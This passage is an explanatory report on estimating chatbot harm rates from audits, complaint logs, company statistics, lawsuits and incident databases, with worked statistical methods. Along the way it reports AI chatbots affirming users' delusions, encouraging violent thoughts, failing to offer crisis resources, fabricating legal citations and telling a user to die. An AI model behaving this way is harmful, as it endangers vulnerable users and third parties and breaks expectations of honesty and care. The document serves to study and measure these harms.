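Auditors should sample the unflagged group too, even though this means reading thousands of harmless conversations. In the GitHub test, the model that made no false flags also missed 101 of the 202 toxic discussions. Anyone who checked only its flags would have found every one correct, but counted only half of the toxic discussions. Asking a second model is not a good substitute. Rahman and colleagues had two smaller models label the same discussions and looked at the ones on which they disagreed, but this caught only about 5% of the first model's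 errors.

The limit of 1,200 is high because the clinicians spread their 5,000 checks over every kind of conversation. They could divide the unflagged group into parts, such as conversations that mention a drug and those that don't, and check more conversations from the parts where harm is more likely. They should also check more of the conversations that the judge model almost flagged. The analyst must then estimate the rate of harm in each part separately and multiply it by the number of conversations in that part.

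### The audit of Ash

Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, has two ways of responding to a user at risk of suicide or self-harm. The conversational model can suggest a crisis line, and a separate classifier checks the user's messages and can display a banner with the same kind of help. To measure how often both fail, Stamatis and colleagues randomly sampled 20,000 conversations of at least three messages from users who had agreed to share their data for research. They reviewed the sample in two stages.

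A judge model labelled each conversation four times. For the September batch, the researchers followed up on a conversation if it was flagged even once. For December they required three flags, because the September rule had produced more false flags than the clinicians could handle. The clinicians then reviewed the flagged conversations that the classifier had not caught.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
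|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge model | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| No risk found | 231 | 33 | 264 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Risk confirmed but no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The number of flagged conversations fell from 576 in September to 224 in December, mostly because the rule became stricter. The December rule would have excluded 318 of the September conversations, which had only one or two flags, and left 258. None of those 318 was a failure, which suggests that the stricter rule missed few failures.

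All three failures involved self-harm rather than suicide. In one conversation, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end. In another, the user promised to contact someone, but Ash gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash calmed the user but didn't offer crisis resources, which the user had received a week earlier. Stamatis and colleagues counted all three, though they could have argued that some were harmless.

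The failure rate depends on the denominator:

| The 3 failures divided by | Rate |
|---|---|
| 80 conversations in which clinicians confirmed a risk | 3.75% |
| 344 conversations sent to clinicians | 0.87% |
| 800 flagged conversations | 0.38% |
| 20,000 conversations in the sample | 0.015% |

Stamatis and colleagues emphasise the 0.38%, but 264 of those 800 conversations showed no risk, so no failure was possible in them. The paper's methods section defines the main measure as the share of conversations with clinician-confirmed risk that lacked crisis resources, which would be 3.75%. That overstates the rate for all users at risk, because it leaves out the conversations in which the classifier worked. If all 456 of those involved a real risk, the rate would be 3 in 536, or 0.56%.

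To find out what the judge model had missed, clinicians also reviewed 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000, without seeing the automatic labels. Six showed a risk of suicide or self-harm. The judge model had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis resources in each. With no failures in 600 conversations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.5% on the failure rate.

Stamatis and colleagues present this 0.5% limit as similar in size to the 0.38%, but the two can't be compared because the first is a share of all conversations and the second is a share of flagged ones. In a sample of 20,000, a rate of 0.5% would mean 100 failures, while the audit found 3. The percentages look alike because both are three divided by several hundred. In 3 / 800 the three is the number of failures, and in 3 / 600 it comes from the rule of three. If clinicians had reviewed 6,000 conversations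 and found no failure, the evidence for Ash's safety would have been ten times stronger, but the limit would have been 0.05%, which is no longer close to 0.38%.

The right comparison is with 3 failures in 20,000 conversations, or 0.015%. The blind review is consistent with that rate, but also with one about 33 times as high.

Stamatis and colleagues narrow this range by adjusting for the judge model's sensitivity. The judge flagged all six conversations used to measure its sensitivity, so its sensitivity could be as low as 54%, and the 3 known failures could represent about 5.5. This calculation assumes that the judge is as likely to flag a failure as any other conversation in which the user is at risk. But Ash had recognised the risk in all six conversations. If a user hints at self-harm so indirectly that both Ash and the classifier miss it, the judge is probably more likely to miss it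 too. This is the same problem as positive dependence between complaint channels, and it makes the estimate too low.

The blind review also gives reason to doubt the classifier's 456 catches, which the clinicians did not check. If all of them were real, they and the 80 confirmed cases would make up 2.7% of the sample, and 600 random conversations should have included about 16 at-risk users. The clinicians found 6, and the probability of finding so few by chance is below 1%. Either many of the catches were false alarms, or the blind reviewers applied a stricter standard. If the blind review is right, about 200 of the 20,000 conversations involved a risk, and the 3 known failures are 1.5% of those.

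Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth received research funding from it. The transcripts are confidential, so outsiders can't check the labels, but they can redo the arithmetic because the paper gives the counts at every stage. The results apply only to users who agreed to share their data, and they may trust Ash more or be less distressed than other users.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

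In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT's active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users that summer, so these shares would correspond to about 500,000 and 1 million people.

These figures count users at risk, not failed responses or injuries. tportal's *OpenAI uvodi sustav upozorenja za mentalno zdravlje u ChatGPT-u*, a Croatian news article from May 2026, described the 0.07% as users with signs of psychotic or manic episodes connected to AI use, but OpenAI's estimate doesn't identify what caused the symptoms. Some of these users would have had them without ChatGPT, and some may have received good advice.

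OpenAI said the figures came from an initial analysis and might change materially as its methods improved. The categories overlap, so adding 0.07% and 0.15% would count some people twice. OpenAI also acknowledged that finding a useful share of the relevant conversations means accepting some false flags. But the announcement doesn't give the detection system's sensitivity or specificity, so nobody outside the company can apply the Rogan–Gladen correction. If the system wrongly flagged even one user in 2,000, false flags could account for most of the 0.07%.

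Weekly shares are also hard to convert into yearly ones. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same people showed suicidal signs every week, and almost 8% if different people did each week. The actual figure must be in between, but OpenAI would have to follow users over time to find it.

OpenAI gave less information about how often ChatGPT responded badly. It estimated that an update had cut by 65% the rate of responses that fell short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It didn't give the rate before the update, so readers can't work out how many bad responses remained. The responses are also hard to judge, since clinicians who rated them agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

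Later releases have covered other subjects. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) quotes figures on time spent and responses to break reminders from OpenAI's first report on teenagers, from October 2026. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that newer OpenAI models followed safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Converting these test scores into a prevalence would require knowing how often real users have such conversations and how closely the simulations resemble them.

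### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations with *disempowerment potential*, meaning those that could leave users with false beliefs about reality, or lead them to make judgments or take actions that don't reflect their own values.

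A small language model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. It rated 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300, as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. For example, Claude might confirm a user's delusion that the government is plotting against her.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, a user had done something that did not reflect their own values, such as sending a message Claude drafted and regretting it. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice have no reason to come back and say so.

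The confidence intervals are very narrow, for example 0.045% to 0.052% for acted-on false beliefs, but they reflect only chance in the sample, not errors by the models that did the rating. If the larger model had wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce about two-thirds of the 0.076%. In tests, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but that figure would include cases where the model chose "severe" and the human chose "moderate". The screening step causes some undercounting, because it loses just over 10% of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

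The overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of the total. The overall rate would therefore fall if more programmers started using Claude, and it doesn't necessarily apply to ChatGPT or any other chatbot.

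Sharma and colleagues studied over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential were more likely to get a thumbs up than the average rated conversation, and so were those in which users had acted on false beliefs. Negative ratings are therefore a poor place to look for this kind of harm. Disempowerment potential in the rated conversations also rose during 2025, but the cause could be a change in who chose to give ratings.

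### What transcripts leave out

A transcript seldom shows what happened after the conversation, so the audit can't estimate how often dangerous advice injures someone.

Some conversations may no longer exist when the company draws its sample, because people may delete chats that embarrass or upset them and companies erase others after a fixed time. Sharma and colleagues had to study trends in the rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited period. The invented chatbot's company would lose fewer conversations if it sampled every week instead of at the end of the quarter. It could also count the deletions and check whether users delete more after conversations about medication.

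An audit of single conversations can also miss harm that builds up over months. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages, about 20,600 per person, spread over many conversations. One person kept pasting the same ritual text into new conversations to restore the chatbot's personality. A clinician who read only one conversation might find it strange without realising how far the delusion had gone. To find such cases, the company would have to sample users instead of conversations and read each user's history in order.

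Harm to third parties is even harder to see. If a father asks about his daughter's medicine and gives her the wrong dose, the transcript contains the advice but not what happened to her. Some users in Anthropic's study confronted people they believed were conspiring against them, who had no part in the conversation. Moore and colleagues found that chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of the cases where users disclosed them, but a chat log can't show whether anyone was hurt. Reviewers can record that a response put someone else at risk, but the company has to look for the outcome in other records.

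### Public and donated conversations

Outside researchers usually can't draw a random sample from a company's records, so they use conversations that people have chosen to share, some of them in public collections such as WildChat. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that the people whose chats are in these collections chose an unusual interface, so the samples lean towards technical users. People with something private to discuss may also avoid a service that publishes their chats.

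Researchers can avoid the unusual interface by asking people to donate their existing histories, but the donors still select themselves. The 202,590 conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected came from people who do small paid tasks online and were willing to share their histories for money. Two-thirds were men, and the median age was between 24 and 32, depending on the country. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella state that their results don't represent the countries' populations.

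A larger collection doesn't remove this bias. If people who have received dangerous advice are half as likely as others to share their chats, the rate in the collection will be about half the true rate, whether it has 20,000 conversations or 20 million.

The logs Moore and colleagues collected are an extreme case. They recruited people who reported harm, many of them through a support group, and excluded logs without evidence of delusions. The logs are valuable for learning how delusions develop, but researchers can't use the finding that 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking to estimate how common delusions are among chatbot users.

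Donated logs can still help with a random audit by providing extra harm cases on which to test the judge model. The 20 cases in the invented audit are too few to measure its sensitivity well. If the judge flagged 18 of them, the 95% interval for sensitivity would run from 68% to 99%. Because the people involved recognised the harm and came forward, the donated cases will probably be more dramatic than average and may be easier for a judge model to detect. Even with more cases, the labels can be uncertain. Moore and colleagues' judge model scored 0.57 against human labels on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human labellers scored 0.61 among themselves on a similar measure.

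## Using an audit to find the share of harms reported

The audit of the invented chatbot puts the quarter's harm cases at about 2,000, and the complaint log contains 120 of them. The reporting fraction is therefore

r = 120 / 2,000 = 6%,

and the multiplier is 2,000 / 120, or about 17. Comparing the complaints with the poison centre's reports had suggested a reporting fraction of 20%, which now looks far too high.

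The 120 complaints are a full count for the quarter, so the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the 20 cases that the auditors found. The auditors' 95% interval for the total number of cases was 1,200 to 3,100. This means that between about 4% and 10% of cases were reported, which gives a multiplier of 10 to 26 cases per complaint. Narrowing that range requires a larger audit, since a longer complaint log would barely help.

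Multiplying the 120 complaints by 17 only returns the audited total, so the multiplier adds no information about the quarter it came from. It is useful for estimating the total in a later quarter without an audit, provided people still report the same share of harms.

An analyst might instead look up how many of the 20 audited users had complained. In the example, one had, which suggests a reporting fraction of 5%. But the 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 25%, because this method uses only one of the 120 complaints.

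The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) made a similar comparison for hospitals. Reviewers searched the medical records of 770 randomly chosen Medicare patients for harm (*Adverse Events in Hospitals*). HHS OIG then asked hospitals whether those events were in their incident-reporting or other surveillance systems (*Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*). According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals replied about 266 events. Of these, 49% were missing from the systems and the inspectors could not classify another 16%, so the reporting fraction was between 35% and 51%.

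An earlier estimate, in HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, was lower, at 14%. The earlier figure covers only incident-reporting systems, so the two are not fully comparable, though hospitals may also have become better at recording harm.

Hospital staff had not considered 46% of the missing events to be harm. The same could happen at the chatbot company if its support agents used a narrower definition of harm than its clinicians. The reporting fraction would then look low partly because agents had rejected valid complaints.

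### The anchor-stream design

The company can also combine the two lists into one estimate. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (Lyles, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a retirement community that offers voluntary disease tests on Monday mornings. Residents who feel ill are more likely to come, so the results can't show how common the disease is. After voluntary testing closes, the staff also test a random sample of all residents, which the paper calls the *anchor stream*.

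Because the sample is random, residents who came in the morning are as likely to be in it as those who stayed away. The two lists are therefore independent by design, even if the volunteers are unusual. For the invented chatbot, the complaint log replaces the voluntary tests, and the transcript audit is the anchor stream.

Lyles and colleagues set four conditions, which a chatbot company can meet to varying degrees:

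1. Random selection must not affect who volunteers. The company should draw its sample after the period for complaints has closed, and should not contact the selected users before then.
2. The staff must be able to link the results of both lists to the same person. The company can do this with the conversation identifier, if the complaint form records it.
3. Very few of the people selected may be unreachable or refuse. For transcripts, the equivalent problem is deletion.
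4. The test must be accurate, although later versions of the method relax this.

The method works even if the voluntary list contains only confirmed cases, as a checked complaint log does. Doerfler and colleagues work out the method for this kind of list.

To derive the estimator, let C be the number of harm cases in the complaint log, U the unknown number of harm cases without a complaint, and f the sampling fraction. Here C is 120 and f is 20,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.01. Each of the U cases has a chance f of being in the audit, so the auditors should find about f × U of them. Call the number they actually find a. Then U is about a / f, and

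total = C + a / f = 120 + 19 / 0.01 = 2,020.

Only the 19 cases without a complaint are scaled up. The twentieth is already among the 120.

The ordinary two-list formula gives 120 × 20 / 1 = 2,400 for the same data. If two of the audited users had complained instead of one, it would have given 1,200, and if none had, it would have required dividing by zero. The anchor-stream estimates in those two cases would have been 1,920 and 2,120. They vary much less because the company knows the sampling fraction and doesn't have to infer it from one or two matches.

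### When the complaints improve precision

The standard error of the anchor-stream estimate is about

√(a × (1 − f)) / f = √(19 × 0.99) / 0.01 ≈ 434.

For the audit alone, the same formula with 20 cases gives an error of 445. Adding the complaint log therefore reduces the error by less than 3%.

Complaints make the estimate more precise because the cases they contain have no sampling error. If they contain a share r of all cases, only the remaining 1 − r contribute sampling error, so the standard error is multiplied by about √(1 − r). A reporting fraction of 6% reduces the standard error by about 3%. A fraction of 50% would reduce it by about 29%, and 75% would halve it.

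Doerfler and colleagues used a much fuller list to estimate how many of 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta had suffered a recurrence. After reviewers checked the hospitals' reports, the list held 64 recurrences. A random sample of 200 patients contained 19 more that were not on it. The estimate is 64 + 19 / 0.194, or about 162. The checked list covered about 40% of the total, and including it reduced the standard error from 23.7 to 19.1.

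If a company has several incomplete lists, Doerfler and colleagues suggest merging them into one, because the random sample is independent of all of them. The invented chatbot's complaints, poison-centre reports, and press and court records contain 182 different cases. Using all of them would raise the known share to about 9% but reduce the standard error by only about 5%. When so few harms are reported, the company would gain far more by auditing more transcripts.

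### Errors in the two lists

False complaints inflate the total unless the analyst removes them. Ge and colleagues showed how to do this with the same Atlanta patients, starting from the 83 recurrences that the hospitals had reported before anyone checked them. The random sample included 17 of those reports, and 14 of the 17 (82%) were correct. They therefore counted the 83 reports as about 68 recurrences, added the estimate for unreported ones, and got 156. A standard two-list estimate without the correction gave 178.

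False reports also reduce the benefit of combining the lists. In simulations by Ge and colleagues, the combined estimate varied 17% less than an estimate from the random sample alone when 72% of the reports were genuine, but only 5% less when 39% were.

To make this correction, the chatbot company's clinicians have to check the complaint log itself, as they did to arrive at the 120. The company's audit covers 1% of conversations and would include only one or two of its complaints, too few to estimate what share are genuine.

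The auditors make mistakes too. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the design to cases where the tests used for both lists are imperfect. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction separately to people on and off the voluntary list. If the chatbot's auditors recognised only 80% of harm cases, the 19 unreported cases would become about 24 and the total would rise to about 2,500. If they recognised every case but wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 10,000, two of the 19 would be false and the total would fall to 1,820.

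The method assumes that the analyst knows these error rates, which for medical tests come from the manufacturer. The company would have to measure its own clinicians' error rates. It could mix the 120 complaint conversations into the audit without marking them and see how many the clinicians flag. This would probably overstate how often they catch harm, since harm that a user noticed is likely easier for a clinician to notice too.

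When clinicians check a complaint, the user has already told them what to look for, but in the audit they have no such help. If they miss more cases in the audit as a result, the estimated total will be too low and the reporting fraction too high.

### Reporting fractions for different groups

A single reporting fraction can hide large differences between kinds of harm. Suppose that the clinicians in the invented example also note whether each piece of dangerous advice could have killed the user:

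| | Complaints | Audited cases without a complaint | Estimated total | Reporting fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially fatal | 36 | 2 | 236 | 15% |
| Other | 84 | 17 | 1,784 | 5% |
| All | 120 | 19 | 2,020 | 6% |

Potentially fatal advice makes up 30% of the complaints but only about 12% of all harm cases, which would make users three times as likely to complain about it as about other harms. This comparison is uncertain because the estimate that users report 15% of potentially fatal cases depends on two audited cases. The 95% interval around two cases allows anything from about 60 to 760 potentially fatal cases in total, so the reporting fraction could be anywhere from 5% to 60%.

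Estimates of American fraud losses have to be made without a measured reporting rate for the most serious cases. FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) describes a study that checked the agency's complaint database for the victims in nine of its fraud cases. On average, 2.0% of victims had complained in cases with average losses below $1,000, and 6.7% in cases with higher average losses. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, although people who lost that much account for 93% of all reported losses.

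The FTC therefore had to guess what share of losses above $10,000 is reported. If 6.7% of them are reported too, Americans lost $195.9 billion to fraud in 2024. If all of them are reported, the total was $31.3 billion. The sixfold difference comes entirely from these larger losses, which the study did not cover.

A multiplier can't estimate the harms in a group that doesn't complain at all. Suppose 5 of the 19 unreported cases in the chatbot audit were in Spanish, and the complaint log contains no Spanish cases because the form is in English. The audit then suggests about 500 harm cases in Spanish, but multiplying zero complaints by any number gives zero. People who use the chatbot through another company's app may also be missing from the log, because they complain to that company instead.

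To study such a group, the company can sample it more heavily. If 200,000 of the quarter's conversations are in Spanish, a 1% sample contains 2,000 of them. Drawing 10,000 instead would raise the expected number of Spanish harm cases from 5 to 25. The analyst then applies the estimator to each language separately, using that language's sampling fraction, and adds the totals.

The company also needs to know which group each case in both lists belongs to. It can tell the language from the conversation, but often not the user's age. The FTC had the same problem, with no age given for about 27% of the losses in its calculation. It assumed people who left out their age were similar to those who gave it and had lost comparable amounts.

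### When complaints double

In the next quarter, a news story about the invented chatbot appears and complaints double to 240. A new audit finds 22 harm cases in 20,000 conversations, or about 2,200 across all conversations. The reporting fraction has therefore risen to 240 / 2,200, or about 11%, and the multiplier has fallen to about 9. Using the old multiplier would have given an estimate of about 4,000 harm cases and suggested that the product had become twice as dangerous.

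The number of complaints equals the number of harm cases times the fraction reported. Complaints doubled because harm cases rose by a factor of 1.1 and the fraction reported rose by a factor of about 1.8. Anyone who estimated harm by multiplying complaints by a fixed number would wrongly conclude that harm cases had doubled.

Two audits of this size can't measure the change in harm precisely. Allowing for chance in both, the change in the true number of cases could be anything from a fall of about 40% to a rough doubling. If the number had doubled, the second audit would have found this few cases relative to the first only about 4% of the time. So the company has fairly good evidence that harm did not double, but no evidence that it rose by 10%.

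### When to repeat the audit

A multiplier goes out of date as reporting habits change. How soon depends on the size of the original audit as well as on the speed of the change. An audit that finds k harm cases has a relative standard error of about 1 / √k, or 22% for 20 cases. Suppose that the reporting fraction typically moves up or down by a share d each quarter, and that the movements are unrelated. After t quarters it will typically have moved by about d × √t. This equals the audit's own error when

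t = 1 / (k × d²).

A company could use this as a rough deadline for the next audit. If the audit found 20 cases and the typical movement is 10% a quarter, the deadline is 5 quarters. If the movement is 20%, the deadline is just over one quarter. An audit that found 100 cases would have a deadline of one quarter even at 10%, because a more precise multiplier loses its precision after smaller changes in reporting. The company can't know d until it has done several audits, so it should start by repeating them every quarter.

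The variance formula also shows how large each audit should be. For a target standard error s in the total, the required sampling fraction is

f = U / (s² + U).

If there are 1,900 unreported cases and the target is 200, or about 10% of the total, then f is 4.5%, or roughly 91,000 transcripts. Lyles and colleagues also base their planning on the share of cases expected to be on the voluntary list, since a fuller list leaves fewer cases to estimate from the sample.

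Complaint counts can give an early warning that harm or reporting has changed. If neither changes, chance alone will usually keep the invented chatbot's complaints between about 98 and 142 a quarter. A count that falls outside that range, after adjusting for any change in the number of conversations, is a reason for a new audit. A count inside the range doesn't rule out a rise in harm, because a fall in reporting can offset it.

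Some events call for a new audit whatever the complaint count:

- The company moves the complaint button or changes the form. The FTC cites research on a redesign that made its own reporting website easier to use. Reports rose substantially, and the share from people identified as older adults rose most, although some of them may simply have been more willing to give their age than before.
- The chatbot gets publicity. Reporting may rise quickly and then fall back, so one audit during the surge and another a few months later would be sensible.
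- A new model replaces the old one. If its mistakes are harder to spot, complaints may fall even if it gives dangerous advice just as often.
- A new group starts using the chatbot, for example after a launch in another country or an agreement with schools.

Sampling every week makes it easier to respond to events such as a news story. The company could draw about 1,540 conversations a week instead of 20,000 at the end of the quarter. A typical week would yield only one or two harm cases, but the analyst could combine the weeks before the story and compare them with the weeks after it.

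### What an outside evaluator needs

The company usually holds both the complaint log and the conversations, so it can calculate a reporting fraction that nobody else can check. It also has reasons to prefer a low audited total, which makes the product look safer and the complaint system look more effective.

The company could at least publish the five numbers used in the calculation. For the invented chatbot, these are the 2,000,000 conversations in the quarter, the 20,000 in the sample, the 120 confirmed harm cases in the complaint log, and the harm cases the audit found with a complaint (1) and without one (19). Anyone could then redo the calculation, but they would have to trust the company's numbers.

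To check the sample, an evaluator needs to know which conversations the company left out and how many conversations users had deleted. The company should first fix a numbered list of conversations, and the evaluator should then choose the random numbers. If the company draws the sample itself, it can repeat the draw until it gets a favourable sample.

The labels are harder to check. The evaluator can reread the 20 transcripts that the clinicians judged dangerous, but the more serious risk is that they missed others. Suppose she rereads 1,000 of the 19,980 transcripts they judged harmless and finds no harm cases. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the 19,980 could still be harm cases, which is about 60, or three times as many as the audit found. She would learn more by secretly adding transcripts with known dangerous advice before the clinicians start, and counting how many they recognise.

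To check the complaint log, the auditor needs to see both accepted and rejected complaints, and the company's reasons for each decision. She could also submit test complaints through the app to find out whether they reach the log under the right heading. She also needs the identifiers that link complaints to conversations. Because this work involves private conversations, she may have to do it on the company's own systems and take away only the counts.

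The hospital inspectors had much of this access. They selected the patients and arranged their own review of the medical records for harm, but relied on the hospitals to say whether an event was in the hospitals' systems. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that the hospitals had recorded 94 of the harm events, were required to report 15 of those to federal or state authorities, and reported 5. An evaluator who saw only those reports would have learned very little.

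## Checking complaints against lawsuits, press reports and surveys

An evaluator who can't see a company's complaints or conversations can still look for cases of harm in court files, news reports, surveys and official filings. These cases aren't a random sample, so they rarely show how much harm there is in total. But they can show that an estimate is too low, and the company can use them to test its complaint log.

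### Floors and outside multipliers

Press and court records contain 30 confirmed cases of harm involving the invented chatbot, so at least 30 occurred that quarter. Adding the complaints and poison-centre reports raises this minimum to 182 different cases. The minimum requires no assumption about who complains, only that each case is real and counted once. If an audit produced an upper limit below 182, the company would know that the auditors had missed cases or that the sample was faulty.

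Floors are most useful for harms too rare for an audit to find. If none of the 20,000 audited conversations contains advice to combine two drugs that are fatal together, the rule of three still allows for up to 300 such conversations in the quarter. If court files contain 4, the total is between 4 and 300, a wide range that excludes zero.

The press and court records can also provide a multiplier for complaints. Of the 30 people in those records, 12 (40%) had complained in the app, so the multiplier would be 2.5. This gives a total of 300, the same as the earlier comparison of the two lists, but the audit found about 2,000. Chance can't explain the gap, because the 95% interval around 12 in 30 runs from 23% to 59%, which gives totals of about 200 to 530.

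The people in the press and court records were therefore much more likely to complain than the average person harmed, nearly seven times as likely if the audit is right. To reach a lawyer or a journalist, a user has to notice the harm and blame the chatbot. We guessed earlier that 30% of harmed users do both, and that a fifth of those complain. This selection alone would raise the share who complain from 6% to 20%. The remaining doubling could be because these cases are more severe, or because people who are willing to sue are more determined.

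An outside multiplier is correct only if the outside cases lead to complaints as often as the average case does. These cases lead to complaints more often than average, so 300 is only a cautious lower estimate. If lawyers had told their clients not to contact the company, 300 could have been too high.

The company can learn more by tracing the 18 people whose complaints it could not find. If a support agent filed some of their complaints under "billing", the company has found a fault it can fix, whatever the true total is.

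### Lawsuits

A lawsuit requires an injury that a court can recognise, a defendant with money and a lawyer willing to take the case. A user who doubled her tablets on a chatbot's advice and felt dizzy for a day probably won't find a lawyer, though a family whose son died might. Court files therefore contain mostly severe injuries, and mostly ones involving large companies.

The number of suits also depends on how lawyers find clients and when they file. A firm that advertises for clients may file several suits in one week. Other suits may be filed years after the conversations they concern, so the count for a recent quarter will probably grow.

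Settlements can keep the facts from becoming public. Mengesha and colleagues cite a CNN report from January 2026 that Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, and Google had agreed to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health. When a case settles, no judge or jury decides whether the chatbot caused the injury, and a confidentiality clause may prevent the family from discussing the case. If the parties settle before anyone sues, there is no court record.

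A count of court cases may reveal little about how common a harm is, as wrongful arrests show. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many Americans the police arrest because facial-recognition software misidentified them. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented 10 cases up to the end of 2024, all of which had reached a court or the press. Seven federal agencies had run about 60,000 facial-recognition searches by April 2023, but state and local police, who run most searches, publish no totals. Mengesha and colleagues could find nothing to connect the 10 cases to the 60,000 searches, so they declined to give an estimate. There were at least 10 wrongful arrests, and others may have gone uncounted because people arrested after a bad match may never learn that the police used the software.

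Courts are better placed to record one kind of AI failure, the citation of cases that don't exist. When a lawyer files a document citing precedents that a chatbot made up, the judge and the opposing side both see it, and the opposing side has a strong reason to check the citations. A ruling that identifies the false citations confirms the failure, so a list of such rulings provides a good minimum count. The list leaves out filings that nobody checked and disputes that settled before a ruling. Even with a complete list, calculating a rate would require the number of filings drafted with AI, which courts don't generally record.

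### Press reports and incident databases

Mengesha and colleagues explain that for a harm to enter a public incident database, someone has to detect it, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. These steps resemble those that lead to a complaint, and the losses multiply in the same way. If half of the cases that reached each of the six steps passed it, fewer than 2% of all cases would enter the database.

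Journalists prefer events that are new, dramatic and easy to explain, so the databases are skewed toward the same kinds of events. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithm cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses both incidents as examples, so both reached a database. But one screenshot is enough to document the first, while documenting the second took measurements from several outlets, in a country that English-language reporters cover less.

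Volunteers also influence which incidents a database records. Mengesha and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named people. Most contributors apparently submit articles they come across rather than searching systematically. The database therefore depends heavily on what a small group of people happens to read, and entries could increase simply because one of them has more free time.

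Support groups attract a different set of people. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, has gathered almost 450 accounts of delusions linked to chatbots, from 31 countries (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*). Its founder says that only about 5% of the conversations began with someone looking for therapy, but warns that people choose to submit their stories. People already in treatment, for example, may turn to a therapist instead of the group. The accounts are enough to show that companies should look for delusions beyond conversations that start with mental health, but not to estimate what share of delusions start elsewhere.

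News stories and support groups are therefore most useful at the beginning of an investigation. They can reveal a kind of harm that the company had not thought to define, and provide confirmed cases to count toward the minimum estimate. The mix of cases they contain is weak evidence of the mix in the whole population.

### Self-harm conversations: three cases or four million

In their case study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues combined incident databases with usage figures. They asked in how many conversations a year an American user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages or fails to discourage them.

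The databases contained very few individual cases. The OECD's monitor had one for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, a software search found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six were about individuals, three about safety tests, and three about broad patterns.

The software nevertheless put the AI Incident Database's count for 2025 at between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that comes from two of the broad entries, one about a statement by OpenAI on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and one about harmful chatbot personas. The OpenAI statement counts people at risk, whether or not ChatGPT answered them well, so the figure isn't a minimum number of confirmed cases. It also can't independently support the main estimate, because both rely on OpenAI's figures.

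For the main estimate, Mengesha and colleagues multiplied four quantities:

1. They estimated how many Americans used any chatbot each week from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic among chatbots, and the share of its users who live in the United States (about 18%). The result rises from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 0.15% of those users have a relevant conversation each week, which is OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT.
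3. They multiplied by the number of weeks.
4. They assumed that chatbots fail in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

This gives about 2.4 million failures in 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, and about 4 million failures in 12 million conversations in 2025. Failures rose by a factor of about 1.7 while the number of conversations tripled, so the failure rate fell from 60% to about 33%.

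The yearly totals hide a rise and a steep fall. The same assumptions give these weekly figures, with the number of users in July 2025 based on steady growth over the year:

| | US users per week | Relevant conversations per week | Assumed failure rate | Failures per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 34 million | 51,000 | 60% | 31,000 |
| July 2025 | about 165 million | 248,000 | 60% | 149,000 |
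| December 2025 | 243 million | 365,000 | 8% | 29,000 |

By the end of 2025, there were slightly fewer failures each week than at the start of 2024, even though the yearly total had grown by two-thirds. A reader who saw only the yearly totals would think the problem was still growing. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

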